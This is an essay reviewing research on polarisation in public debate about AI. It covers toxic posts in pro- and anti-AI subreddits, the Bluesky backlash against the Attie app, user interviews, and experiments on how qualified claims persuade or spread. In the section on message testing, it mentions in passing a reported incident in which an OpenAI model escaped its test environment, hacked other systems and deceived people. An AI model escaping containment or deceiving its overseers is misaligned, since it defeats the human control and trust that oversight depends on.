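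The researchers collected all 931,640 posts from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026. About 336,000 remained after they removed deleted posts and those with fewer than five words of text. They took their definition of toxicity from Perspective, a tool for filtering comments. A post is toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make someone leave the discussion. A post calling AI's opponents "clueless fools" is toxic, for example. Strong criticism of AI or of a company, such as a complaint that ChatGPT fails at simple arithmetic, didn't count unless it became insulting.

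Three of the researchers labelled 766 posts by hand and tested several language models against those labels. The best model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This was roughly the same as the researchers' agreement with one another on posts from the conflict communities (0.69) before they discussed their differences. The model missed 24 of the 112 posts they had labelled toxic, often because the insult was sarcastic, and wrongly flagged 32 of the other 654. The researchers then used it to label the whole collection.

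| Communities | Posts analysed | Toxic posts | What the toxic posts attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI (4) | 14,433 | 35.6% | People who oppose AI: 67.2% |
| Anti-AI (15) | 41,447 | 29.1% | People who support AI: 46.5% |
| Mixed (2) | 8,896 | 24.7% | The two sides about equally: 39.0% and 41.2% |
| All conflict communities (21) | 64,776 | 30.0% | – |
| General AI (4) | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies: 67.5% |

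The gap between 30.0% and 4.4% is too large for labelling errors to explain. In the hand-labelled sample from the general communities, the model flagged more posts as toxic than the human labellers did, so the true gap may be wider.

Multiplying each community's rate of toxic posts by the share aimed at each target shows that about 24% of all posts in the pro-AI communities were toxic attacks on AI's opponents, and about 14% of posts in the anti-AI communities were toxic attacks on its supporters. In the general communities, at most 1.4% of posts were toxic attacks on anything other than AI systems and companies. Toxic attacks on the other side are therefore common in subreddits that people join to argue about AI, which fits the description of affective polarisation. But these people chose to join, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how most people who discuss AI treat those who disagree.

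A few large subreddits account for much of the pattern. r/DefendingAIArt supplied 94.3% of the pro-AI posts, and 37.2% of its posts were toxic, compared with 9.8% in the other three pro-AI communities combined. On the anti-AI side, toxic posts in the three largest subreddits mostly targeted people, while those in several smaller ones mostly targeted the technology. In r/clankers, which takes its name from an insult for robots, 84.1% of toxic posts were aimed at AI systems. When Zhang and colleagues gave each subreddit equal weight, the differences in toxicity between pro-AI, anti-AI and mixed communities were no longer statistically significant, so the table doesn't show that one side is more toxic than the other.

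The conflict communities grew from 124 posts in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026 without becoming much nastier. The toxic share rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, and the monthly share has since stayed between 26.7% and 35.2%. In March 2025, when OpenAI released an image generator and users shared large numbers of pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts rose by 141%, but the toxic share hardly changed. The main change over the period was that more people joined in, though someone who followed these subreddits would have seen far more insults each year and could easily have concluded that people were growing angrier.

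### What the count leaves out

The study covers posts that start a discussion but not the replies, which would show how others received a qualified view. Nearly half of the original posts in the conflict communities had no text beyond a title, and the researchers removed them. Many were presumably images and memes, which may have been either more or less hostile than the rest.

Much of the quarrel is also about art. Subreddits with "art" or "artist" in their names supplied 37% of the analysed posts from the conflict communities. r/AIDangers, the name closest to the subject of catastrophe, supplied about 2%, and the researchers excluded r/ControlProblem, which discusses controlling advanced AI, because its scope was too narrow. The hostility rates may not apply to arguments about extinction, because an illustrator who thinks an image generator copied their work has a more personal grievance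 than someone who disputes a forecast.

The labels show which side a post attacked, but not whether its target was moderate. One possible sign of hostility towards moderates is that some toxic posts attacked the community's own side. Averaged across subreddits, 16.3% of toxic posts in pro-AI communities attacked people who support AI, and 7.8% of those in anti-AI communities attacked people who oppose it. Some of these posts could be attacks on allies seen as conceding too much. They could also be labelling errors, because the model mislabelled which side was attacked in five of the 88 posts that both it and the human readers classed as toxic.

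The study also found that each side used Reddit's moderation tools against the other. In 2023 the moderators of one anti-AI subreddit announced that they were banning pro-AI users by hand because the bots that normally did it were down. Three years later, someone in a pro-AI subreddit asked why it had no bot to ban members of anti-AI subreddits. A bot that bans people for belonging to the other side's subreddit would also ban people with moderate views who joined both to hear each side's arguments, regardless of what they had said.

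To test whether people attack moderates for being moderate, researchers would need to study replies in a mixed community such as r/aiwars. They would label each original post as pro-AI, anti-AI or qualified, and work out each replier's side from their earlier posts. Then they could compare how each side treats the three kinds of post.

Suppose anti-AI users send toxic replies to 20% of wholly pro-AI posts, 10% of qualified posts and 2% of wholly anti-AI posts, and pro-AI users do the reverse. People with qualified views would be right that both sides attacked them. But each side would be reacting to the part it disagreed with, and would attack moderates less often than outright opponents. If anti-AI users instead sent toxic replies to 25% of qualified posts, they would be attacking moderates more often than outright opponents, which would be good evidence for the complaint.

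The researchers would have to compare posts of similar length on similar subjects, and record cautious wording separately from a middle position, since someone can state an extreme view tentatively. Even then, they would miss people who had stopped posting because of the abuse.

### Attie, an account that thousands blocked unseen

Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, has a reputation for hostility to AI. Many of its users had left X. In 2024 the company said it had "no intention" of training AI on their posts. On 28 March 2026, at a developer conference, its former chief executive Jay Graber and its technology chief Paul Frazee announced an AI app called Attie.

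heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds* explained that users describe in ordinary language the posts they want to see, and Attie writes the code for a feed that selects them. It was a separate, optional app, and only invited testers could use it. The company also planned to let people build whole social apps with it. Toni Schneider, the interim chief executive, called it "very people-focused", and Graber said that AI should "serve people, not platforms".

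Within two days, Attie's account was the second most blocked on Bluesky, after Vice President JD Vance's. Tangermann (2026), in *Bluesky Users Respond With Overwhelming Disgust to Platform's New AI*, quoted a user who had asked, "How do we block it?" He wrote that nobody should be surprised, given the network's "notoriously anti-AI user base".

The number of blocks is less informative than it sounds. Applied Humanism's *What 143,000 Blocks Actually Mean* (2026) pointed out that almost none of the people who blocked Attie could have used it. It also called the comparison with Vance misleading, because people who block Vance have usually seen something he posted. People can reasonably object to a product they haven't tried, but a block doesn't record why someone made it. Some may have been protesting, and others may only have wanted to keep an AI account out of their feeds.

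Bluesky also lets users share lists of accounts to block all at once, so one person's judgement can produce thousands of blocks. Yan's *A Spark of the Anti-AI Backlash (on Bluesky)* describes an earlier case in which a Hugging Face developer released a dataset of Bluesky posts. Users then put many of the company's other researchers on anti-AI blocklists, along with people like Yan who only discussed machine learning. Anyone who applies such a list blocks every account on it, whether the account's owner is enthusiastic about AI or has reservations.

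ForkLog reported that Bluesky had 43 million registered accounts, so about one in 300 had blocked Attie. Because many registered accounts are inactive, a fairer comparison may be with the 1.9 million that liked at least one post on an average day in early 2025. By that measure, there was about one block for every 13 active accounts, which is a lot for an app that had existed for a few days, though most of Bluesky had not blocked it.

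Some of the criticism had little to do with AI. In *The Marshmallow Test*, an account of the conference, the developer Trezy complained that Bluesky had celebrated its community's projects and then signalled that it was willing to "eat them alive". One of those projects, Graze, was already a tool for building custom feeds. ForkLog reported complaints that Bluesky still lacked basic features, such as sending images in private messages. A more favourable commentary, which borrowed the title of TechCrunch's report, *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, argued that the product was about accessibility rather than AI, because it let people who couldn't write code control what they saw.

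### Twenty people who set conditions

That summer, Mahinpei, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This*, interviewed 20 people who used Bluesky, Mastodon or both. (Mastodon is a similar network made up of independently run servers.) They included ordinary users, developers, moderators and people who ran servers. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and covered seven possible uses of generative AI:

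- writing a post from the user's bullet points
- making an image to go with a post
- shortening a post
- correcting its grammar and spelling
- summarising the posts in a feed
- choosing posts to suit preferences the user has stated
- helping users work out what those preferences are

The interviewer asked how people felt about each use, whether they would accept others doing it, and what would change their minds. Hardly anyone was simply for or against AI. Participants' answers depended on the technology (who controlled it, how much it harmed the environment, whose work had trained it), on how a network introduced it (whether users could switch it off and knew it was there), and on what people used it for. One participant thought AI could shorten an announcement but shouldn't shorten something where a person had "poured out [their] heart". Another distinguished between a small model running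 on a local machine and a service such as ChatGPT, which would send private messages to an outside company.

Participant P12 shows how these conditions can combine. P12 had used Bluesky for three years and Mastodon for five, and had experience as both a developer and a moderator or server administrator. P12 worried about AI's effect on the environment and about authorship, since companies had trained their models on other people's work. These concerns led P12 to avoid making AI art, because P12 thought artists would probably suffer most from the technology.

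P12 found summaries of a feed harder to judge. P12 first thought they would come between creators and their audiences, but while talking realised that a summary could explain why everyone was suddenly discussing some topic, and said, "Okay, I've actually softened my take on this". P12 wanted people to have more control over recommendation systems and to be able to see how they worked. P12 also accepted that some of the objections could weaken as more people ran models on their own computers.

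Readers would have taken P12 for an opponent of AI if P12 had posted only the opinion about images, and might have guessed the opposite from the one about summaries alone. It is also unclear from P12's principles whether P12 would accept Attie, which offered users more control over what they saw but relied on Anthropic's Claude rather than a model that users ran themselves. The paper doesn't report whether P12 blocked it.

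Another participant, P16, thought using AI to choose posts was "mostly good" if users could say what they wanted and change it later, but less good if someone with a profit motive held the controls. The first part of that answer comes close to describing Attie. But Bluesky is a company, so P16 might have liked Attie's design and still distrusted its owner. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest that the backlash may have combined several objections of this kind, though they don't claim to know why any particular person rejected the app.

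Some participants found they were less opposed to AI than they had thought. P1 began with the position "AI bad!" and said at the end that this view had definitely changed. P10 felt "not as anti-AI as I might have thought". Others, such as P7 and P19, understood their own opinions better but didn't change them much.

The interviews can't show how common such views are. The twenty participants volunteered to discuss AI with researchers for most of an hour, so they are probably more reflective than average. Asking what would change someone's mind also encourages them to state conditions, and an uncompromising opponent may want to sound reasonable to a polite interviewer. The researchers didn't compare what participants said in the interviews with what they had posted.

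### Neutral users in separate crowds

A much larger study gives some support to the idea that, a year before Attie, many Bluesky users weren't firmly on one side. Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues (2025), in *Politics and Polarization on Bluesky*, collected the network's activity from December 2024 to May 2025 and examined ten political topics. For each topic, a language model read up to ten of each user's posts and reposts and labelled the user as for, against or neutral.

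Of about 170,000 users who discussed AI, 72% were neutral, 27% were on one side and 2% were on the other. The published table doesn't show which side is which, but the 27% were probably critics, because the study also found a group of posts that it labelled "AI Concerns and Backlash". By contrast, 17% of users were neutral on the Trump administration and 82% opposed it.

Users labelled neutral did not necessarily hold qualified positions. The researchers only spot-checked the labels, and found that the model often counted a headline or a plain statement of an event as neutral. A user who reposted ten alarming news stories about AI without comment could have received the same label as someone who wrote careful posts about its drawbacks and benefits. Among users who took a side, one side outnumbered the other by more than ten to one. The press's description of an anti-AI user base was probably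 right about which side was larger, but it left out most of the people in the discussion.

Salloum and colleagues also grouped users by whose posts they shared, regardless of content. On AI, this produced two groups that rarely reposted each other. Most users in both groups were neutral (93% in one and 70% in the other), although a diagram of the groups would look like a debate between two camps. The groups may have formed around different specialist vocabularies, professions or circles of friends. Users' positions on one topic were also only weakly related to their positions on the others, so there was little sign of sorting.

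The study ended ten months before Attie appeared, and opinion may have hardened in the meantime. Its stance labels and the interviews are too weak to show how many Bluesky users hold conditional views, but neither fits the claim that nearly everyone there rejects AI outright.

### Why conditional views look absolute in public

The simplest explanation is that people with the firmest views may post most often. In a group of 100 users, for example, 20 might be certain about AI and 80 might accept it under some conditions. If the 20 post about it ten times each and the 80 post once each, the certain minority writes 200 of the 280 posts, or 71%. Someone reading those posts would reasonably conclude that most people were certain. This is one way false polarisation could arise without anyone exaggerating their opinion.

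Salloum and colleagues found that on an average day about 1.9 million Bluesky accounts liked something but only 1.0 million posted, so at least 860,000 took part without writing anything. The figures cover all subjects, not just AI, and don't show whether the quiet users were more moderate than those who posted.

Some people stay quiet because their view doesn't fit the format. In October 2026, after another round of arguments about AI on Bluesky, dame.is wrote in *On Attie, atproto, and AI* that every short post they began on the subject "felt woefully inadequate". They spent a couple of weeks writing an essay instead, and by then other people had been arguing for days. One blogger's experience can't show how common this is, but the problem would affect anyone whose opinion comes with several conditions. "No AI on Bluesky" fits easily into a post, but a statement that AI may help people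 choose what they read, provided that it runs locally, artists have consented to the training and anyone can switch it off, takes up much more space and gives readers more to dispute.

Blocking shows even less of what a person thinks. If P16 had blocked Attie over its owner's profit motive, that block would have counted the same as one from someone who hates all AI. Journalists could report the number of blocks within hours, while interviewing 20 people took a summer.

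The most committed people are not necessarily the most abusive. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit users who proposed or discussed practical steps against AI were less likely to write toxic posts than others in the same subreddit. Some of the worst abuse may come from people who enjoy the fight and care less about its outcome.

Researchers could measure the difference between private and public views by interviewing a random sample of users and, with their permission, reading their posts about AI. They could then check whether people with conditional views posted less, left the conditions out of their posts, or received more hostile replies. Any of these would produce the same angry feed, but only the last would mean that moderates were being punished for speaking.

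Companies also have to judge their users by what is visible. Graber responded to criticism of Attie by saying, "We hear the concerns about AI", and Briefly's *New Bluesky AI only slightly less unpopular than JD Vance* quotes a promise to look for ways to respect the preferences of people who had blocked Attie. In October, Bluesky expanded Attie beyond building feeds. heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie“ auf* (2026) reported that the company preferred to advertise the new version on X, the rival network many of its users had left.

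## Experiments on how audiences receive qualified claims

An experiment can show whether people would have received a view about AI better without its qualifications, which counting insults or interviewing users can't. Researchers could tell half of their participants that AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other half that the chance is about 10% but could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 30%. If they assign the versions at random, any large difference between the groups in belief, trust or anger probably comes from the added range.

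Experiments on how audiences receive qualified claims about AI risk are very hard to find. Campaigners and academics tested many messages about AI in 2025 and 2026, but they mostly varied the danger, the speaker or the story, not how certain the claim sounded. The best evidence on qualified claims comes from research on other subjects, including restaurants, unemployment figures and criticism of Australia.

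### What the AI message tests varied

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw 15 random sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children second and those about existential risk last.

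This was a ranking, so the extinction theme could have come last even if all 18 messages had persuaded people. People can also believe a warning without wanting to sign a petition about it, and Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did make people more worried about it. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes people defensive by reminding them of death. If so, a more qualified version might do better, but they didn't compare the two. Their paper is also openly a guide to mobilising the public, written at organisations that aim to do this.

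*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservatives and liberals turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. The first script supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, the firm changed both the speaker and the evidence, replacing the executives' warnings with a real incident in which an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

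The incident probably helped, but the second script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction and replaced a weak argument about AI making people dumber. Engagious gives no figure for the size of the effect and didn't assign people to the scripts at random. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe, which matters for anyone whose view is mixed.

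Field's reading experiment came closest to testing the effect of tone, since one text was a sober summary and another a vivid scenario. Reading them barely changed AI experts' views. The texts also had different authors and arguments, so even a clear result would have been hard to attribute to tone.

Stories seem to affect ordinary readers more. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one of several stories about AI risks, and every story raised concern. The study compared the same people before and after reading, as Kestin and Soares did at Harvard, so some of the change could come from answering the questions twice.

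A poll by the Institute for Family Studies, *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a measured statement can at least be popular. Sixty percent of American voters agreed with Pope Leo XIV's statement that people who build AI need to make "moral discernment" central to what they do. Senator Josh Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man got 44% agreement, and a statement by Marc Andreessen got the least of those tested. But the statements differed in speaker, subject and tone, and a call for moral discernment is easy to agree with.

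### What people click on and share

There is much more research on sharing, though it concerns politics and general news, not AI. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed 2.73 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news organisations and members of Congress, mostly from the years before the 2020 election. They counted words that referred to either political side, such as "leftist" or a politician's name. Each word about the opposing side was associated with about 67% more shares, compared with 14% for a negative word and 10% for a moral-emotional one. In posts by members of Congress alone, the figure for words about the opposing side was 99%.

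At that rate, a post that would otherwise get 100 shares gets 167 with one such word and about 279 with two. However, the study is correlational, and posts that name an opponent may be shared more because they cover bigger news stories. Rathje and colleagues also counted mentions of opponents whether or not they were hostile, so a Republican's post conceding that Democrats had a point would have counted too. Such posts are presumably rare, so the average is a poor guide to how often they are shared.

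Experiments give better evidence that negative wording in headlines causes more clicks. The website Upworthy used to show different headlines for the same story to randomly chosen visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these tests from 2013 to 2015 in *Negativity drives online news consumption*. In a headline of average length, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

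The 2.3% increase is relative to a low base, since on average 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it. Among 100,000 people, one more negative word would therefore mean about 1,422 clicks instead of 1,390. An extra 32 clicks hardly matter to one article, but an editor who keeps choosing the headline that gets more clicks could change the tone of a whole site.

Two of the study's other results are less discouraging for qualified claims. Words associated with fear slightly reduced clicks, so a frightening headline about AI won't always get more clicks. Longer headlines got more clicks, so adding a condition needn't reduce them, although complicated wording did slightly worse. However, Upworthy's editors chose the words, so headlines with a negative word may have differed in other ways. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, Rasmussen,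 Rathje and colleagues (2025) later analysed 43,932 headlines. They found that the effects of negative words and of words about group identity add up, so a headline with both benefits from each.

Social networks also decide which posts people see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the top ten tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking system, which predicts what people will react to, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then rated all of them in random order. The differences below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings normally vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

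| Rating | Twitter's ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wanted such political tweets | −0.18 |

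So the system favoured angry political tweets that people said they wanted less. Milli and colleagues then reordered the same tweets by what users said they wanted. Anger and partisanship fell, mostly because tweets from the reader's political opponents disappeared. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. Many people apparently object to political hostility mainly when their own side is the target.

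The users Milli and colleagues studied were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study covered a single moment for each of them. Longer experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which the study cites, found no significant effect of ranking on hostility between the parties. Ranking can still affect what people write if they learn which posts get a response.

Retelling may also remove the doubts attached to a claim. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) reports an experiment in which people read a cautious text and a confident text about artificial sweeteners. Some read the originals, while others read versions that AI systems had retold about a hundred times in a row. Readers rated the retold versions as more credible, more convincing and more confidently written, even when the original had been full of hedges. This fits the suggestion by Anthis and colleagues that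 messages about AI lose their conditions as they spread. The experiment doesn't show that people drop conditions in the same way, and the extra credibility didn't lead to an equal change in what readers intended to do.

These studies show that hostility and negativity help a post spread, and a qualified claim often contains less of both. But none of them compared a qualified post with an unqualified one, and a cautious forecast that expresses contempt for the other camp would probably spread quite well.

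### When qualification persuades

Qualified claims do better in studies of belief. Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) combined decades of experiments on messages that mention objections. Messages that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than those that ignored the other side, and their authors seemed more credible. Raising an objection without answering it made messages slightly less persuasive, though this wasn't true of advertisements. Someone who warns about AI should therefore gain by admitting that earlier scares about technology proved unfounded and explaining why this one is different. They would probably persuade fewer readers if they made the admission without the explanation.

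*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, by Nathan Young and a co-author, describes an informal test. About 570 Americans estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a substantial loss of human power, read an argument, and then gave a new estimate. In the first round, every argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. In the main round, without the counterarguments, 20% of estimates went up and 15% went down.

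The rounds used different people, the first was tiny, and the authors call the poll "small and scrappy". Participants also rated a dummy argument, that AI might contribute substantially to music production, as one of the three most compelling, though they may have meant that it was a good argument about music. If the counterarguments were sound, readers were right to lower their estimates, so a message can persuade fewer people and still leave its readers better informed.

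Admitting doubt can make a speaker more or less persuasive, depending on their expertise. In *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* (2010), Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala gave people restaurant reviews by an expert or an amateur, who sounded either certain or unsure. The expert was more persuasive when unsure, and the amateur when certain. Karmarkar and Tormala's explanation is that an unsure expert surprises people, so they read the review more closely. Closer reading makes the review more persuasive only if its reasons are good. The effect also depends on readers accepting that the speaker is an expert, and in the AI debate they often don't.

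The way uncertainty is expressed also affects trust. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants saw figures such as the unemployment rate alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal warning that the true figure might be higher or lower. They noticed the uncertainty in both formats, but the range reduced their trust in the number and its source only a little, while the verbal warning reduced it more.

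This result is probably weaker for forecasts of catastrophe than for unemployment figures. Statisticians can calculate the likely error of a survey, and the range is usually narrow. A range of 2% to 30% for an AI catastrophe is someone's judgement, and it is wide enough to support very different policies. Experts also disagree about what the range should be. In a 2020 review of experiments on scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that error ranges and probabilities usually did no harm and sometimes helped, but that disagreement among experts tended to reduce belief and trust. A researcher who says "my estimate is 10%, give or take" is only giving an error range, but the public will often hear it next to an expert who says 99%, and so will also hear experts disagreeing.

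Two experiments in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) found that messages about a scientific consensus raised support for AI, though the experiments concerned beneficial uses rather than risks. In an informal poll of 570 Americans, the argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising people's estimates of the danger. A reader suggested that this was because the argument implied that experts put the risk at around 5%, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%. On this explanation, an accurate report of expert concern reassured people who had started above 5%.

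### When people punish the speaker

People judge the person who makes a claim as well as the claim, and taking a middle position can hurt a speaker's reputation. *When and Why "Staying Out of It" Backfires in Moral and Political Disagreements* (Ike Silver and Alex Shaw, 2022) reports 11 experiments with 4,383 people, using invented scenarios, videos of real press conferences and games played for money. Participants often trusted someone who refused to take sides less than someone who openly disagreed with them. They suspected that the person who refused was hiding an opposing view.

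Of these experiments, Silver and Shaw's come closest to the moderates' complaint, but they found distrust only when the refusal looked strategic. People didn't distrust someone who seemed to hold a genuine middle view, or who had nothing to gain by keeping quiet. The experiments were about moral and political disputes in general, not AI.

The distinction helps to classify moderates in the AI debate. A company that avoids the subject because it sells to both camps should expect suspicion. A researcher who says that catastrophe is unlikely but worth guarding against has stated a view and given a reason for it, so observers have less reason to be suspicious. But observers have to guess which kind of moderate they are looking at. Someone who works for an AI company may sincerely hold a middle view and still look strategic, because the employer benefits from it.

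In *It's OK If We Say It, But You Can't* (2002), Matthew Hornsey and colleagues showed Australians criticism of their country, attributed either to another Australian or to a foreigner. Participants were less defensive when the same words came from an Australian. Hornsey and Armin Imani (2004) found that having lived in Australia didn't help foreign critics much. People's reactions depended on whether they thought the critic cared about the group and wanted to improve it.

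On this evidence, a committed accelerationist would take a point about AI risk better from another accelerationist than from Yudkowsky. The same would apply to someone at MIRI hearing from a colleague, rather than from Andreessen, that some fears are exaggerated. But in *United We Stand*, Amarina Ariyanto, Hornsey and Cindy Gallois (2010) asked Muslims in Indonesia to respond to criticism of Muslims by a Muslim or a Christian, and the Muslim critic was no longer better received when the researchers emphasised religious conflict. A camp in the AI debate that sees itself as in a fight may likewise respond to criticism from its own members much as it does to criticism from opponents.

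Labelling a speaker as biased beforehand can make them less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT, which tried to correct it. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The message reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Calling a person a "doomer" or "shill" may have a similar effect, but this experiment tested a chatbot discussing economic policy, not people debating AI, and people may be quicker to dismiss a chatbot than a human.

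ChatGPT kept most of its persuasive effect despite the warning. Someone watching an argument on X might expect a larger drop.

### Persuasive to readers, unpopular online

The studies of persuasion suggest that a careful claim can do well, while the studies of sharing suggest that it will do badly. Both can be right, because they measure different things. Everyone in a persuasion experiment reads the message because the researchers show it to them, but most people on a social network never see it unless others pass it on.

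Suppose a careful post about AI reaches 10,000 people and changes the minds of 4% of them, or 400. A second version adds a jab at "doomers" and changes the minds of only 3%, but it reaches 67% more people, in line with the figure from Rathje and colleagues. It persuades 501 of its 16,700 readers. The careful version would have to persuade just over 5% of its readers to match that. This assumes that the jab causes the extra sharing and that readership grows in proportion to shares, neither of which is certain.

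The careful post's author would also get a misleading impression of how readers received it. Suppose 200 of its 10,000 readers are firmly in one camp or the other, and a quarter of them send an angry reply. The author sees 50 attacks from both sides and no sign of the 400 people who changed their minds, since few people write to say so. The author could then honestly report that moderation had been punished, even if an experimenter correctly found that it had worked.

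How well these findings apply to AI depends on the audience. Most Americans are worried or ambivalent about AI but don't belong to a camp. They resemble the ordinary readers in the experiments on giving ranges and answering objections, so those findings probably apply to them reasonably well. The findings on sharing and on critics of groups depend on people identifying with a side, so they fit someone with "e/acc" in their account name, or a regular in an anti-AI subreddit, much better than they fit a typical Pew survey respondent.

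Who counts as an insider is also less clear in the AI debate than in a study of Australians. Field cites the researcher Vael Gates, who interviewed about 100 AI experts and found that machine-learning researchers preferred material about AI risk written by other machine-learning researchers. Hornsey's work would predict this preference. But this material was also more technical and less philosophical, so they may have cared more about its content than its authors.
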